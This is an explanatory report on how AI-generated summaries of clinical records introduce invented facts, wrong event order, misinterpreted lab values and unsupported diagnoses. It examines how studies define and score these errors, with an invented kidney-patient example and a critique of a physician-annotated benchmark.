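# Hallucination, wrong chronology and misread lab values in AI summaries of clinical records: how the errors are tested

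## Clinical record summaries and the errors they can contain

A clinical record summary is a short account of a patient's condition and treatment, condensed from the much longer file that a hospital or clinic keeps. Doctors and nurses have long written these summaries themselves, but in the past few years hospitals have begun to generate them with large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text and produce new text. The generated summaries usually read well, but they can contain invented facts, events in the wrong order, misinterpreted laboratory results, and diagnoses that the file does not support.

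AI summaries of clinical records are already common. Epic, an American company that sells record software to hospitals, says its chart summary feature is used more than 16 million times a month, nearly three times as often as in November 2025.

### What the record holds

An electronic health record (EHR) is the digital file of a patient's notes, test results, orders, medications and letters. Notes are free text where a clinician describes what the patient reported, what the examination showed and what should happen next. Laboratory results are stored in tables, and each row has a number, a unit, a date and usually a reference range, which gives the values the laboratory treats as normal. Medication orders have start and stop times. The same event can therefore have an exact time in one part of the record and an approximate one ("started last week") in another.

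Much of the free text repeats earlier notes. In *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*, Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia (2022) examined 104 million notes and found that 50.1% of the words duplicated earlier documentation. About half of the duplicated text came from notes by the same author and half from notes by someone else. In *Length and Redundancy of Outpatient Progress Notes Across a Decade*, Rule and colleagues (2021) found that notes became 60% longer between 2009 and 2018.

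Copying text from earlier notes saves time, but it can introduce errors about when things happened. "Started ibuprofen yesterday", for example, is false when pasted into a later day's note. In *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste and Its Impact* (2026), copied text made up half of all characters in notes by resident physicians, and temporal errors were the only kind significantly associated with the share of copied text. Clinicians interviewed for *Copy Tools in the Electronic Health Record* (2025) admitted that they sometimes forgot to update pasted text, especially on hectic days.

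### From record to summary

The software selects parts of the record and combines them with a prompt, the written instructions for the model. The model then generates the summary from both.

*Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026) describes these steps for an early Epic tool that physicians at UC San Diego Health tried in August and September 2024. The tool drew on hospital discharge summaries, emergency physicians' notes and outpatient physicians' notes, so a laboratory result could reach the model only if someone had written it into one of them. Every site used the same fixed prompt. The model was the original GPT-4 of March 2023, with a combined limit for input and output of 8,192 tokens (word fragments), or roughly 6,000 English words. One physician complained that the limit had left room for only two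 notes.

Newer models accept far more text; Kahl and colleagues report a limit of 400,000 tokens for GPT-5.1. Newer tools also draw on more of the record. Oracle's *Summaries*, the documentation for a competing record system, lists encounters, results, medications, diagnostic reports and notes as inputs, and each summary links to its sources. *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* (2025) describes a two-step method for heart failure patients. The model first extracts answers to a fixed list of clinical questions, then writes the summary from those answers, with links back to the documents.

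The last step is much the same in all of them. The model produces the text token by token, choosing each token to fit the instructions, the record and the text so far. It produces dates the same way as any other words. Unless the developer adds a separate check, nothing compares the finished sentence with the laboratory table. Even simple arithmetic can go wrong. *Automated generation of discharge summaries* (2025), a study of 25 German summaries, found that the model gave the wrong age in a third of them, even though it had the dates of birth and discharge. The researchers' remedy was to calculate the age beforehand and give it to the model.

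Hospitals mostly want summaries for clinicians who are seeing a patient whose case they don't know or no longer remember. A discharge summary records what happened during a hospital stay and what must follow, for the next clinician to read. A handover note does the same job between shifts or departments. Before an outpatient visit, a summary can replace part of chart review, which means reading the patient's old notes. Epic's *AI for Clinicians* advertises functions for all of these. A related product, the ambient scribe, drafts the note of a consultation from a recording or transcript. Some of the most widely quoted error rates come from that task, which is easier in one respect because a single conversation is short, while a patient's record may cover decades.

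### Three errors in one summary

Consider an invented patient whose record contains five entries.

| Date | Entry |
|---|---|
| 3 March | Creatinine 1.0 mg/dL |
| 4 March | Ibuprofen started |
| 5 March | Creatinine 1.6 mg/dL |
| 6 March | Ibuprofen stopped |
| 9 March | Creatinine 1.1 mg/dL |

Creatinine is a waste product that muscles release and kidneys remove, so its level in the blood rises when the kidneys filter less. Suppose the laboratory's reference range is 0.7 to 1.3 mg/dL. Ibuprofen, a common painkiller, can reduce blood flow through the kidneys. In order, the entries show a normal result, the start of ibuprofen, a 60% rise over two days, the withdrawal of ibuprofen and a near-complete recovery. Most doctors would suspect ibuprofen first and hesitate to prescribe it again, although the sequence does not prove that it caused the rise.

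Now suppose a model generates this summary:

> Creatinine was 1.0 mg/dL on 3 March and 1.6 on 5 March, both normal. The patient then began ibuprofen and stopped it on 6 March. Creatinine was 1.1 on 9 March. The patient has chronic kidney disease.

The word "then" is a chronology error because it wrongly places ibuprofen after the rise, which rules the drug out as the cause. Calling 1.6 "normal" is a laboratory value error. The number is correct, but it is above the normal range.

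The last sentence gives a diagnosis of chronic kidney disease that the record does not support. KDIGO's *Top 10 Takeaways for Nephrologists* (2024), from the international body that publishes guidelines on kidney care, defines the disease as abnormalities of kidney structure or function that have lasted more than three months and have implications for health. The guideline's advice on establishing chronicity also sets a minimum of three months (KDIGO, 2024). The invented record covers six days and ends with a normal result. The diagnosis could still be correct, because the definition also includes markers of kidney damage that nobody measured here.

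The errors also reinforce each other. If a summary lists "chronic kidney disease", a clinician can readily attribute any high creatinine to it, past or future, and if the summary also calls this creatinine result "normal", the clinician has no reason to ask about it.

Researchers have found the same kinds of errors in summaries of real cases. *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments* (2026) reports "timeline collapse", in which a chronic condition appears as a new complaint, and old test results presented as findings from the current visit. Including examples in the prompt reduced both errors but did not eliminate them. In *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer* (2026), Wrenn, Behrens and colleagues had physicians rate GPT-4o summaries of 31 calls about patients with suspected heart attacks. Two summaries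 listed events in the wrong order. Several times, a summary recorded a drug as given when the caller had only considered it or had it ready.

Such mistakes are hard to see. A doctor who checked every number in the invented summary against the laboratory table would find no discrepancy, and every date in the summary is real. The errors are in the words "then" and "normal" and in a diagnosis that the table does not mention. They are also hard to detect from the writing, because a model's wrong sentences are as fluent as its right ones. *A prebill control plane for record integrity* (2026) similarly describes unsupported content in hospital documents as often plausible and surrounded by acceptable text.

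One wrong word can change the clinical meaning of a summary. Kahl and colleagues highlight a summary that misstated the severity of a patient's aortic stenosis, a narrowing of a heart valve. Their table quotes a physician who found "severe" in the note and "moderate" in the summary, but their discussion reverses the two words.

### What counts as a hallucination

Invented content is usually called hallucination, but researchers do not agree on what the term covers. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) notes that the share of papers that define it has fallen steadily since 2021. In early work on text generation, it meant content unfaithful to a given source. This report uses the term in that sense, for a statement by the model that its source does not support. Faithfulness is agreement between a summary and its source.

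Within that sense, an old distinction separates content that contradicts the source from content that the source neither supports nor contradicts. The "then" before ibuprofen is a contradiction, because the record has the drug starting on 4 March. "Chronic kidney disease" is an addition. A checker can identify a contradiction from a specific entry, but must search the whole record to establish that nothing supports an addition.

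Some definitions depend instead on an error's consequences. *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025), in which physicians marked model answers about published cases, first counted any instance in which a model generates misleading medical content. Its November 2025 revision required the output to be wrong, illogical or unsupported in ways that could alter clinical decisions. Suppose a summary gave 7 March, not 6 March, as the day the patient stopped ibuprofen. A strict marker could count that error under the first definition, but it would probably not count under the second because no decision depends on it. The misplaced start of the drug would count under both.

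Inference causes more trouble because doctors expect a note to include interpretation, which by nature is not in the source word for word. Wrenn and colleagues defined a hallucination as information that a rater could not verify in the audio of the call. Under this definition, their raters marked down a summary that named hepatic encephalopathy (confusion due to liver disease), although the caller had mentioned both an altered mental state and cirrhosis. Wrenn and colleagues suggest that future studies score fabrication and valid inference separately.

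Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Literal Summarization*, tried to measure how much the definition of hallucination affects the reported rate. They work at Augnito, which sells clinical documentation software, so they have an interest in the result. They generated notes from 100 consultation transcripts and had a language model (an "LLM judge") grade them. When the judge was told to flag everything the transcript did not state explicitly, the mean hallucination rate was 35.2%. When it was told to accept medically reasonable inferences, the rate on the same notes was 9.1%, close to the 10.4% found by human annotators. The change in instructions does not explain the whole drop, because the second judge also had a medical knowledge base and could look for support in every section of the note. The similar averages also do not show that the judge and the humans flagged the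 same claims. Still, the rate changed nearly fourfold on the same notes, which is a good reason to check how a study defines hallucination before interpreting its rate.

The looser rule carries its own risk. Raised creatinine is associated with kidney disease, so a judge that overlooked the three-month requirement could pass "chronic kidney disease" as a reasonable inference for the invented patient. Vachhani and colleagues would accept, for example, "Likely PUD" (peptic ulcer disease) for a patient with burning stomach pain who takes antacids. But "likely" marks that diagnosis as a hypothesis, and the invented summary has no such word.

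An omission is a clinically relevant fact that is in the record but missing from the summary. If the invented summary had left out the 3 March result, a reader could not have seen that creatinine rose, even though the remaining sentences would have been just as accurate. Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, treated omissions, hallucinations and inaccuracies as separate classes, but *Large language models in healthcare* (2026), a scoping review, classifies clinically consequential omissions as a type of hallucination. Two teams using these different definitions could therefore agree on every fault in the same summaries and still publish different hallucination rates.

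### Faithful and true

A summary is faithful if it agrees with its source, but the source may be wrong. Suppose that on 3 March someone had copied "chronic kidney disease" from another person's chart into the invented patient's notes. A summary that repeated the diagnosis would be faithful but false, and checking it against the record would not reveal the error.

*Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* (2026) tested whether 20 interpreter errors in simulated consultations appeared in the notes produced by two commercial scribes. One scribe carried over 11 of the errors, including 8 of the 10 in which the interpreter had garbled the patient's words. The other carried over 12, including all 10 of those.

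True statements can be flagged as hallucinations when a summary is checked against too little of the record. Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries*, treated one section of the hospital record, the account of the hospital course, as the only source of truth about the patient. By that standard, summaries written by doctors also contained "hallucinations". They point out that these were usually not mistakes, because a doctor may know something that was never written down, that appears elsewhere in the record, or that changed just before discharge. This explanation doesn't apply to a model that sees only the selected text, but reviewers who look at less of the record than the model received will still flag true, well-documented statements as inventions.

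### The unit of an error rate

An error rate can't be interpreted without its unit. The invented summary has three errors. The rate is 100% if it measures the share of summaries with any error, but 75% per sentence, because three of the four sentences are faulty. Checkers often split the text further into atomic claims, the smallest statements that can be true or false on their own. One reasonable split gives nine claims and a rate of 33%. Treating each creatinine value and its date as separate claims raises the total to twelve and lowers the rate to 25%.

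Published figures use all of these units. Hegselmann and colleagues counted 2.60 hallucinations per summary for a version of Llama 2 and 0.70 for GPT-4, but the GPT-4 summaries were about 50% longer, so the gap was wider per word than per summary. In *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, Khoruzhaya, Varyukhina and colleagues (2026) cite hallucination rates of 1.47% to 61.6% in medical summarisation and attribute the spread to differences in task and evaluation method.

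The lower figure matches the result in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025), a study by a team from the scribe company Tortus AI. Clinicians found hallucinations in 191 of the 12,999 sentences in 450 notes that a model had generated from consultation transcripts. The study also gives an omission rate of 3.45%, which Kahl and colleagues quote beside the hallucination rate, but the two rates have different denominators. The omission rate is a share of the 49,590 sentences in the transcripts, of which 1,712 were relevant and missing from the notes. The percentages make omissions look a little over twice as common as hallucinations, but across the 450 notes there were about nine omitted sentences for every hallucinated one.

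## Physicians marking model answers about published cases

Kim and colleagues gave five models the same published cases, asked each model to order the events, interpret the laboratory results and suggest a diagnosis, and had physicians mark the answers. Because the patients and the markers were the same for all three tasks, differences between the error rates should reflect the tasks themselves. The paper first appeared in March 2025. The November 2025 revision leads with different models and tasks, so figures from the two versions do not measure the same thing.

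### The cases and the prompts

The 20 cases came from the Case Records of the Massachusetts General Hospital, a series in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in which doctors present a difficult case and reason towards a diagnosis. Each article opens with a "Presentation of Case", which gives the history, examination and test results. Kim and colleagues looked for cases from a range of specialties that posed a particular challenge, such as a complex diagnosis or detailed laboratory results. They limited the publication dates to November 2000 to November 2018 to exclude COVID-19, although two of the cases they discuss were published in 2019 and 2020.

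The researchers downloaded the articles as PDFs and extracted the text with two programs. One kept all the words but lost the layout, while the other kept the layout but dropped or misplaced some text. GPT-4o then merged the two versions, looked for missing tables and wrote short descriptions of the images. GPT-4o was also one of the five models under test, and the appendix describes no manual check of the merged text. If GPT-4o changed a date or a number at this stage, the error went into the material for the whole experiment.

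The other four models were OpenAI's o1, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and an experimental version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. All five date from 2024 and are several generations old as of December 2026.

Kim and colleagues used one prompt for each task. For chronology it was "Order the key events chronologically and identify temporal relationships between symptoms and interventions." For laboratory data, the model had to analyse the findings and "explain their clinical significance in relation to the patient's symptoms". For diagnosis, they referred the model to the case presentation, laboratory data and images and asked "what would be the possible diagnosis?" A table in the paper includes a longer ordering prompt that requires structured output, but the one timeline they reproduce came from the shorter prompt.

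The physicians marked answers to only three prompts, none of which asks for a summary. The paper lists summarisation among seven possible tests, but the physicians did not mark answers to that one. The resulting rates are therefore evidence about skills that a summary needs, but they do not show how often those skills fail when a model condenses a whole record without being told to attend to dates or laboratory results.

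### The labels and the risk scale

Seven annotators marked the answers independently. All had a medical degree or equivalent clinical expertise, and they included a geriatrician and an ear, nose and throat specialist. They worked in a web tool that showed the case beside the tasks. An annotator highlighted a passage in the model's answer, chose an error label from a menu and assigned a risk level. They could consult outside references such as PubMed. They also had to select the model in the tool, so they presumably knew which one had written the answer.

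The menu had eleven labels, adapted from Hegselmann and colleagues. Nine were for content the case did not support: a condition, procedure, medication, time, location, number, name, word or "other". The last two were "contradicted fact", for statements that conflict with the case, and "incorrect fact", for errors that do not contradict it.

These labels overlap, as the invented kidney patient from the previous section shows. "Chronic kidney disease" is clearly an unsupported condition. The word "then", which put ibuprofen after the creatinine rise, could be either an unsupported time or a contradicted fact. Calling a creatinine of 1.6 "normal" fits none of the number labels well, because the number itself is correct. Two careful physicians could agree about what is wrong with that summary and still choose different labels. There is also no label for omissions, although the physicians went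 on to find many.

An example that Kim and colleagues took from earlier work shows how strict a marker can be. A patient's note said that she denied edema (swelling caused by fluid), and a model's summary said that she denied leg swelling. "Leg swelling" was counted as a hallucinated symptom because edema can occur anywhere in the body. That is strictly correct, but doctors who ask a patient with chest pain about edema usually mean swelling in the legs.

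The risk scale, adapted from Asgari and colleagues, has six levels.

| Level | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No risk | Harmless and without effect |
| 1 | Minor | Hardly affects what clinicians decide |
| 2 | Significant | Might influence a decision, but harm is unlikely |
| 3 | Considerable | Might cause clinicians to make an unsuitable decision |
| 4 | Major | Likely to result in a decision that harms the patient |
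| 5 | Catastrophic | Might kill or seriously injure the patient |

Kim and colleagues stress that physicians rated a substantial proportion of GPT-4o's chronology and laboratory errors as "significant" or "considerable". These names sound worse than their definitions. They are levels 2 and 3, the middle of the scale, and at level 2 the physician thought harm unlikely.

### The error rates

The first version gives these hallucination rates in its text.

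| Model | Chronology | Laboratory data | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 24.6% | 18.7% | 22.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 5.0% | 12.3% | not given |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.25% | 2.25% | 1.0% or 2.25% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.5% | 0.25% | 0% |
| o1 | 0.25% | 0.25% | 0% |

Kim and colleagues conclude that diagnosis had the lowest error rates in all the models. They suggest that the models are better at recognising diagnostic patterns than at extracting facts and times from clinical text. This would be surprising, since most people would expect diagnosis to be the hardest of the three tasks.

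The numbers only partly support the claim that the models did best on diagnosis. GPT-4o did worse on diagnosis than on laboratory data. Claude and o1 did best on diagnosis, but by half a percentage point at most. The text gives two diagnosis rates for Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the higher one equals its rates on the other two tasks. In the sentence with the higher rate, Kim and colleagues also describe GPT-4o's 22.0% as "marginally lower" than Gemini's 2.25%, which is wrong. They acknowledge a possible discrepancy between their output logs and their chart and say it needs investigation. A misplaced decimal point would explain the wording, because 22.0% is marginally lower than 22.5%, but 22.5% would exceed the 22% they give as the top of the range for diagnosis.

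Whether chronology or laboratory data produced more errors also varied by model. GPT-4o and Claude made more errors on chronology, Gemini 1.5 Flash made more than twice as many on laboratory data, and the other two models each had the same rate on both. Error rates varied far more between models than between tasks. On chronology, GPT-4o's rate was nearly 100 times that of o1.

Kim and colleagues do not say what these percentages are percentages of. If each model gave one answer per case, the share of faulty answers could only move in steps of 5%. If each of the seven physicians' verdicts counted separately, there would be 140 verdicts per task and steps of about 0.7%. A rate of 0.25% needs at least about 400 units, which rules out both possibilities and suggests that the units were sentences or individual statements.

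But on that reading, it would be quite a coincidence for three separate sets of answers (Claude's on laboratory data and o1's on both laboratory data and chronology) to come to exactly 0.25%, because answers differ in length. A fixed total of 400 units would explain the three matching figures and several others, but not GPT-4o's 24.6%, because 98 out of 400 is 24.5% and 99 is 24.75%.

If 24.6% is the share of answers with errors, about three out of four GPT-4o timelines had none. If it is the share of sentences with errors, a 20-sentence timeline would have about five faulty sentences.

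### One timeline and three verdicts

Kim and colleagues reproduce one abridged GPT-4o timeline with comments from three physicians. The timeline begins with fatigue and weak legs eight months before the patient came to hospital. Three months later he had numbness and tingling in his feet. Four months before admission two of his lower teeth became loose and fell out, and two days before admission he fell while carrying groceries and hit his face. The timeline then lists bleeding gums and bruised knees under an undated "clinic visit", followed by more bruises in the emergency department. The model suggested nutritional deficiency as a likely cause of several of these findings.

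The first physician objected that the timeline left out a Roux-en-Y gastric bypass the patient had had six years earlier. This weight-loss operation makes the stomach smaller and reroutes the small intestine, so people absorb fewer nutrients after it. The bypass was therefore the most obvious reason for the deficiency the timeline suggested. The physician filed the omission under "other unsupported".

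The second physician noted that the patient had seen a doctor four months before admission and again two days before, and that the timeline did not reflect this. The physician added that the content itself was accurate, but the label was still "condition unsupported".

The third physician wrote that the findings from the clinic and from the emergency department were in the wrong places, and chose "time unsupported". This may well be the same objection as the second physician's, because a timeline that merges two clinic visits into one undated visit cannot have the findings of both in the right place.

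Three physicians read the same answer and wrote three comments, each with a different label. Two comments concern chronology, but only one has the chronology label. The fault that matters most to the diagnosis is an omission, which most studies would not count as a hallucination.

Most of the other chronology faults that Kim and colleagues list are also omissions. They describe the ordering as generally correct, without naming the model. The timeline for a patient with opioid use disorder left out the history of oxycodone and cocaine use. For a patient with a torn coronary artery, it left out treatment with isosorbide mononitrate, a drug that widens blood vessels. For a patient with adenocarcinoma, a type of cancer, it lacked exact dates such as the day of admission. The only listed fault in sequence was in the same cancer case, where the model presented events that happened together as if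 they had followed one another.

The prompt makes this result likely because it is for "key events", so the model has to select events before it can sort them. A physician who disagrees with the selection will mark the answer down even if every event is in the right order. The 24.6% therefore depends on at least two abilities, selecting and sorting, and the paper does not give a separate rate for either. A developer who read it as a sequencing problem might add a program that sorts events by date, but that would not restore the missing gastric bypass.

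### How far the physicians agreed

To measure agreement, Kim and colleagues used what they call an average pairwise Jaccard-like index. The ordinary Jaccard index compares two sets by dividing the number of items they share by the number of different items they contain between them:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The index runs from 0, for nothing in common, to 1, for identical sets. If one physician labels an answer "time" and "condition" and another labels it "time" and "number", they share one of the three labels used, so the index is 0.33. Seven physicians form 21 pairs, and the study averages the index over pairs, cases and models. The average was 0.272 for error type and 0.347 for risk level.

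Kim and colleagues call this moderate agreement. By the ordinary formula, a pair of physicians typically shared little more than a quarter of all the labels either of them used. For the three comments on the gastric bypass patient, the index would be 0 for every pair. Unlike some other measures of agreement, the Jaccard index does not subtract the matches expected by chance. It is also undefined when neither physician marks anything, because the formula then divides zero by zero, so the average depends on how the researchers treated such pairs.

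The figure for risk may understate how well the physicians agreed, because the ordinary Jaccard index ignores the order of the risk levels. If one physician chooses level 2 and another chooses level 3, they score 0, the same as a pair who choose 0 and 5. A measure that gave partial credit for close ratings would probably show better agreement.

Low agreement also makes the error rates hard to interpret, because the paper does not give the rule for combining seven sets of marks into one number. Depending on the rule, the same marks could produce a high rate or one close to zero. If one physician's objection is enough to count as a fault, the GPT-4o timeline has up to three. If a majority must make the same objection, it may have none, since the reproduced comments contain at most one fault that two physicians share.

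Noise of this kind could easily explain the gaps between GPT-4o's three rates, but it is less likely to explain the very large gap between GPT-4o and o1. Still, o1's rates are surprisingly low given that physicians counted omissions, because any list of key events leaves out something that one of seven doctors might want included. If the physicians knew which model they were marking, their expectations may have affected their marking. A future study could settle this simply by hiding the model's name.

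### Laboratory results and diagnoses

In the laboratory task, the models identified most results but often failed to highlight or interpret important abnormal values. The clearest example is again the cancer patient, where the model's answer did not mention a greatly raised blood lactate level. The body produces more lactate when tissues do not get enough oxygen, so a high level can mean the patient is in danger.

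That is a serious failure, but it is another omission. A laboratory value error is a wrong number, unit, date, label or trend, and it needs a different check. A program could compare every value in a summary with the laboratory table and find no mismatch, because the summary contains no lactate value to compare. To catch the omission, the program would have to start from the table and look for abnormal results that the summary leaves out.

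In another example from the paper, a 37-year-old man with a rash had a globulin level of 4.7 g/dL, above the reference range of 1.9 to 4.1. Globulins are a group of blood proteins that includes antibodies, also called immunoglobulins. The model called the level elevated and took it as a sign of increased immunoglobulin production. Kim and colleagues list this as a misinterpretation, on the grounds that the real cause was the activation of many different B cells by HIV. But activated B cells give rise to the cells that make immunoglobulins, so the model's explanation seems incomplete rather than false. The model also gave the right number and correctly labeled it elevated, so its answer would pass a test of whether a model can copy a value and compare it with a range.

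The diagnosis task is even further from testing the error that usually matters in a summary, which is stating a diagnosis that nobody has made. The prompt asks for a possible diagnosis, so the model may offer candidates without committing to one. In the case of the patient with the torn coronary artery, Kim and colleagues faulted the model for not considering a spasm of the oesophagus, which can also cause chest pain.

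"Chronic kidney disease" would be a reasonable entry in a list of possible diagnoses for the invented kidney patient, and a physician might even criticise a list without it. Stated as fact in a summary, it would be an unsupported diagnosis. A model could therefore earn 0% on this task and still write the faulty summary. The zeros for Claude and o1 show that seven physicians found nothing to object to in their suggestions about 20 difficult cases. That is impressive, but it doesn't measure whether the models avoid stating unsupported diagnoses as fact when they summarise a record.

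### Published cases and hospital records

The cases may also have favoured diagnosis. They are old, and according to the project page of Kim and colleagues, anyone can access them after signing up with the journal. The models were trained on text from before 2025, which may have included these articles or discussions of them. A model that had seen a case could recall the published diagnosis without working it out. Recall would help less with the other two tasks, because no article lists the key events in order. It would therefore produce the same pattern that Kim and colleagues attribute to diagnostic ability, and their design cannot separate the two explanations. Testing the models on unpublished cases, or on cases published after their training ended, would remove the doubt.

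Journal cases are also easier to read than hospital records. They are only a few pages long, and doctors and editors have already removed the repetition, resolved most contradictions and chosen which facts to include. A real record is full of copied text and outdated dates, and the decisive result may appear once among thousands. If GPT-4o lost track of two clinic visits in an edited case, there is little reason to expect it to do better on raw notes.

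However, the journal chooses unusual and puzzling patients, and Kim and colleagues picked the harder examples. Most hospital patients have more common illnesses, which should make the diagnosis easier to state correctly. So the study probably underestimates errors due to messy records and overestimates those due to rare diseases, but 20 cases can't show which effect is larger.

### The November 2025 revision

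For the much larger comparison in the revised paper, Kim and colleagues tested 11 models, seven general-purpose and four specialised in medicine, on seven tasks covering medical reasoning and the retrieval of biomedical information. They now reported the share of answers without hallucinations instead of the share with them. The median was 76.6% for the general models and 51.3% for the medical ones.

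A Mann-Whitney test, which compares two groups by ranking their members, gave U = 27.0 and p = 0.012. With seven models in one group and four in the other, there are 28 possible pairings, and a U of 27 means that the general model did better in 27 of them. The p-value matches that result, but the effect size does not. Kim and colleagues report a rank-biserial correlation of −0.64, whereas 27 wins and one loss give a magnitude of 0.93. The error does not change the conclusion that these medical models did worse, but it suggests that the revision, like the first version, needed more checking.

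The best results came with chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. In the first version, the researchers added "Let's think step by step" to the question. In the revision, the share of Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers without hallucinations rose from 87.6% to more than 97%. Across models and tasks, the method significantly reduced hallucinations in 86.4% of the comparisons, after a correction for the number of tests. For MedGemma, a medical model from Google, the share of answers without hallucinations ranged from 28.6% to 61.9%.

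These large gains are difficult to apply to summaries because the tasks correspond to the seven tests of Med-HALT, a benchmark that draws its questions from medical exams and PubMed. Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu published Med-HALT in 2023, and Kim and colleagues had already used it in their first version.

Three of the tests concern reasoning. In the false confidence test, the prompt proposes a randomly chosen answer as correct, and the model has to judge whether it is. In the "none of the above" test, the model has to identify that every option is wrong. The fake questions test checks whether the model treats a nonsensical medical question as real.

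The other four test memory. In three of them, the model has to supply a paper's PubMed link from its abstract, the link from the title, or the title from the link. In the fourth, it has to supply the title from the paper's PubMed identification number. Without a search tool, a model can only do this if it has memorised the pairing, and if it hasn't, it may well invent a plausible title.

A summary tool, by contrast, should find the facts it needs in its input, and its job is to reproduce them without changing them. Seeing that ibuprofen came before the creatinine rise requires no knowledge of the papers in PubMed, and a model that knew every one of them could still get the order wrong. Some exam questions begin with a short patient history, which makes the reasoning tests a little more like record reading, but the mark depends on the answer and not on whether the model got the history right.

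The scoring in the first version had the same focus. A correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 0.25, and the score was the average. A model with 80 correct and 20 wrong answers would score (80 − 20 × 0.25) / 100 = 0.75. The penalty discourages guessing, since choosing randomly among five options would average zero. A second score averaged an answer's similarity in meaning to the correct answer and to the question. Half of that score therefore rewards similarity to the question, which a wrong answer can have as much as a right one.

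In the revision, physicians who audited the remaining hallucinations traced 64–72% of them to failures of causal or temporal reasoning rather than gaps in medical knowledge. This fits the idea that newer models rarely lack the facts and more often connect them wrongly, as in the invented kidney summary.

The percentage is a share of the remaining hallucinations and does not show how many there were. If a model hallucinated in 3% of its answers and the audit's proportions applied to it, causal and temporal failures would affect about 2% of all answers. The abstract also combines the two kinds of failure, so the number of errors about time is unknown from the abstract alone. Physicians reading a wrong answer also have to infer why the model made the error. A false statement about the order of two events may come from poor reasoning or from a misread date.

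Written reasoning may not help with real records. *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (2025) examined the reasoning that models wrote on three difficult tasks with hospital records, one on predicting death and two on diagnosing disease. The records came from MIMIC, a public collection of anonymised files from a Boston hospital. An LLM judge looked for hallucinations, omissions and incomplete reasoning, and the main faults were hallucinations and omissions. GPT-4o made the fewest errors. MeLLaMA, a model trained mainly to answer medical questions, had substantially more omissions and incomplete reasoning. Medical models also did poorly in the revision by Kim and colleagues.

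Human experts confirmed 97.22% of the hallucinations and 97.83% of the omissions that the judge flagged, but these figures do not show how many faults it missed. The test marked the reasoning rather than the final answers, so it does not contradict the gains on Med-HALT. It does show that a model can omit or invent facts about a patient while reasoning step by step, before it starts writing the summary.

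## Scored tests of the order and timing of events

The physicians who marked GPT-4o's timelines for Kim and colleagues objected to both missing and misplaced events, so a single error rate covered two abilities, finding events and placing them in time. A test with an answer key can measure these separately. Researchers decide beforehand which events a record contains and when each happened, and a program compares the model's output with that key. Such tests are still uncommon in medicine. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), a review of grading methods, notes that the literature often mentions temporal reasoning but rarely scores it directly.

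### Scoring a timeline

Clinicians build the answer key by reading a record, listing its events and giving each one a time. *Reconstructing Sepsis Trajectories from Clinical Case Reports using LLMs* (Noroozizadeh and Weiss, 2025) measures time in hours from admission, so a fever that began three days before admission is timed at −72. The model receives the same text and produces its own list of events and times. A program then pairs the model's events with those in the key, accepting different wording if the two phrases are close enough in meaning. In other tests, the model is given the list of events and only has to put them in order, or it answers questions about dates.

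The simplest score for order is the share of event pairs that the model puts in the right sequence, known as concordance. Random ordering would get about half the pairs right. Kendall's tau uses the same count but runs from −1, for a complete reversal, to 1, for a perfect order. If C is the number of pairs in the right order and D the number in the wrong order:

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

The five entries for the invented kidney patient form ten pairs. Here is how four faulty timelines would score.

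| Fault in the timeline | Pairs in the right order | Tau | What a reader might conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of ibuprofen swapped with the creatinine of 1.6 | 9 of 10 | 0.8 | Ibuprofen did not cause the rise |
| The same two events given as simultaneous | 9 of 10, one tied | 0.95 | Ibuprofen may not have caused the rise |
| Creatinine of 1.6 left out | 6 of 6 | 1.0 | Creatinine stayed normal |
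| Last creatinine dated 9 June | 10 of 10 | 1.0 | Recovery may have taken three months |

The first fault is that the score gives every pair of events the same weight. The invented summary gets nine pairs out of ten right, but the pair it gets wrong is the one a doctor needs to decide whether to suspect ibuprofen. That pair counts no more than the order of the first and last blood tests.

The third timeline is arguably worse because it omits the kidney problem, yet its tau is perfect. The program can only compare events that appear in both lists. An ordering score therefore means little without the share of events matched, here four out of five.

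The second timeline needs a version of the formula that allows for ties. He, Arif and colleagues (2026), in *CRAFT*, use tau-b, where T₁ and T₂ are the numbers of tied pairs in the key and in the model's timeline:

τb = (C − D) / √((C + D + T₁)(C + D + T₂))

With nine correct pairs and one tie in the model's timeline, this gives 9 / √(9 × 10), or about 0.95. He and colleagues warn that such partial scores can be high even when the overall sequence is wrong. They also report exact match, which gives credit only if every event is in the right place, so the first three timelines would fail it.

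The fourth would pass, because its order is correct and only a date is wrong. To catch the wrong date, a test has to measure the error in the assigned times. The usual measure is the median error, which is zero here because four of the five events have no error, even though the last blood test is dated 92 days late.

Noroozizadeh and Weiss add a score that averages timing errors on a logarithmic scale and caps them at one year. As they describe it, an event loses about a third of its mark for a one-day error and nearly three quarters for a 30-day error. The logarithmic scale keeps events in a patient's distant past from dominating the result. But a one-day error is enough to move the start of ibuprofen to the date of the high creatinine.

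*A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) uses a scale from 1 to 5 instead of counting pairs. The marker distinguishes minor sequencing errors from events presented out of sequence. A doctor could therefore give the ibuprofen swap the low mark it deserves, but two markers may disagree about which errors are minor.

### From labelled relations to whole timelines

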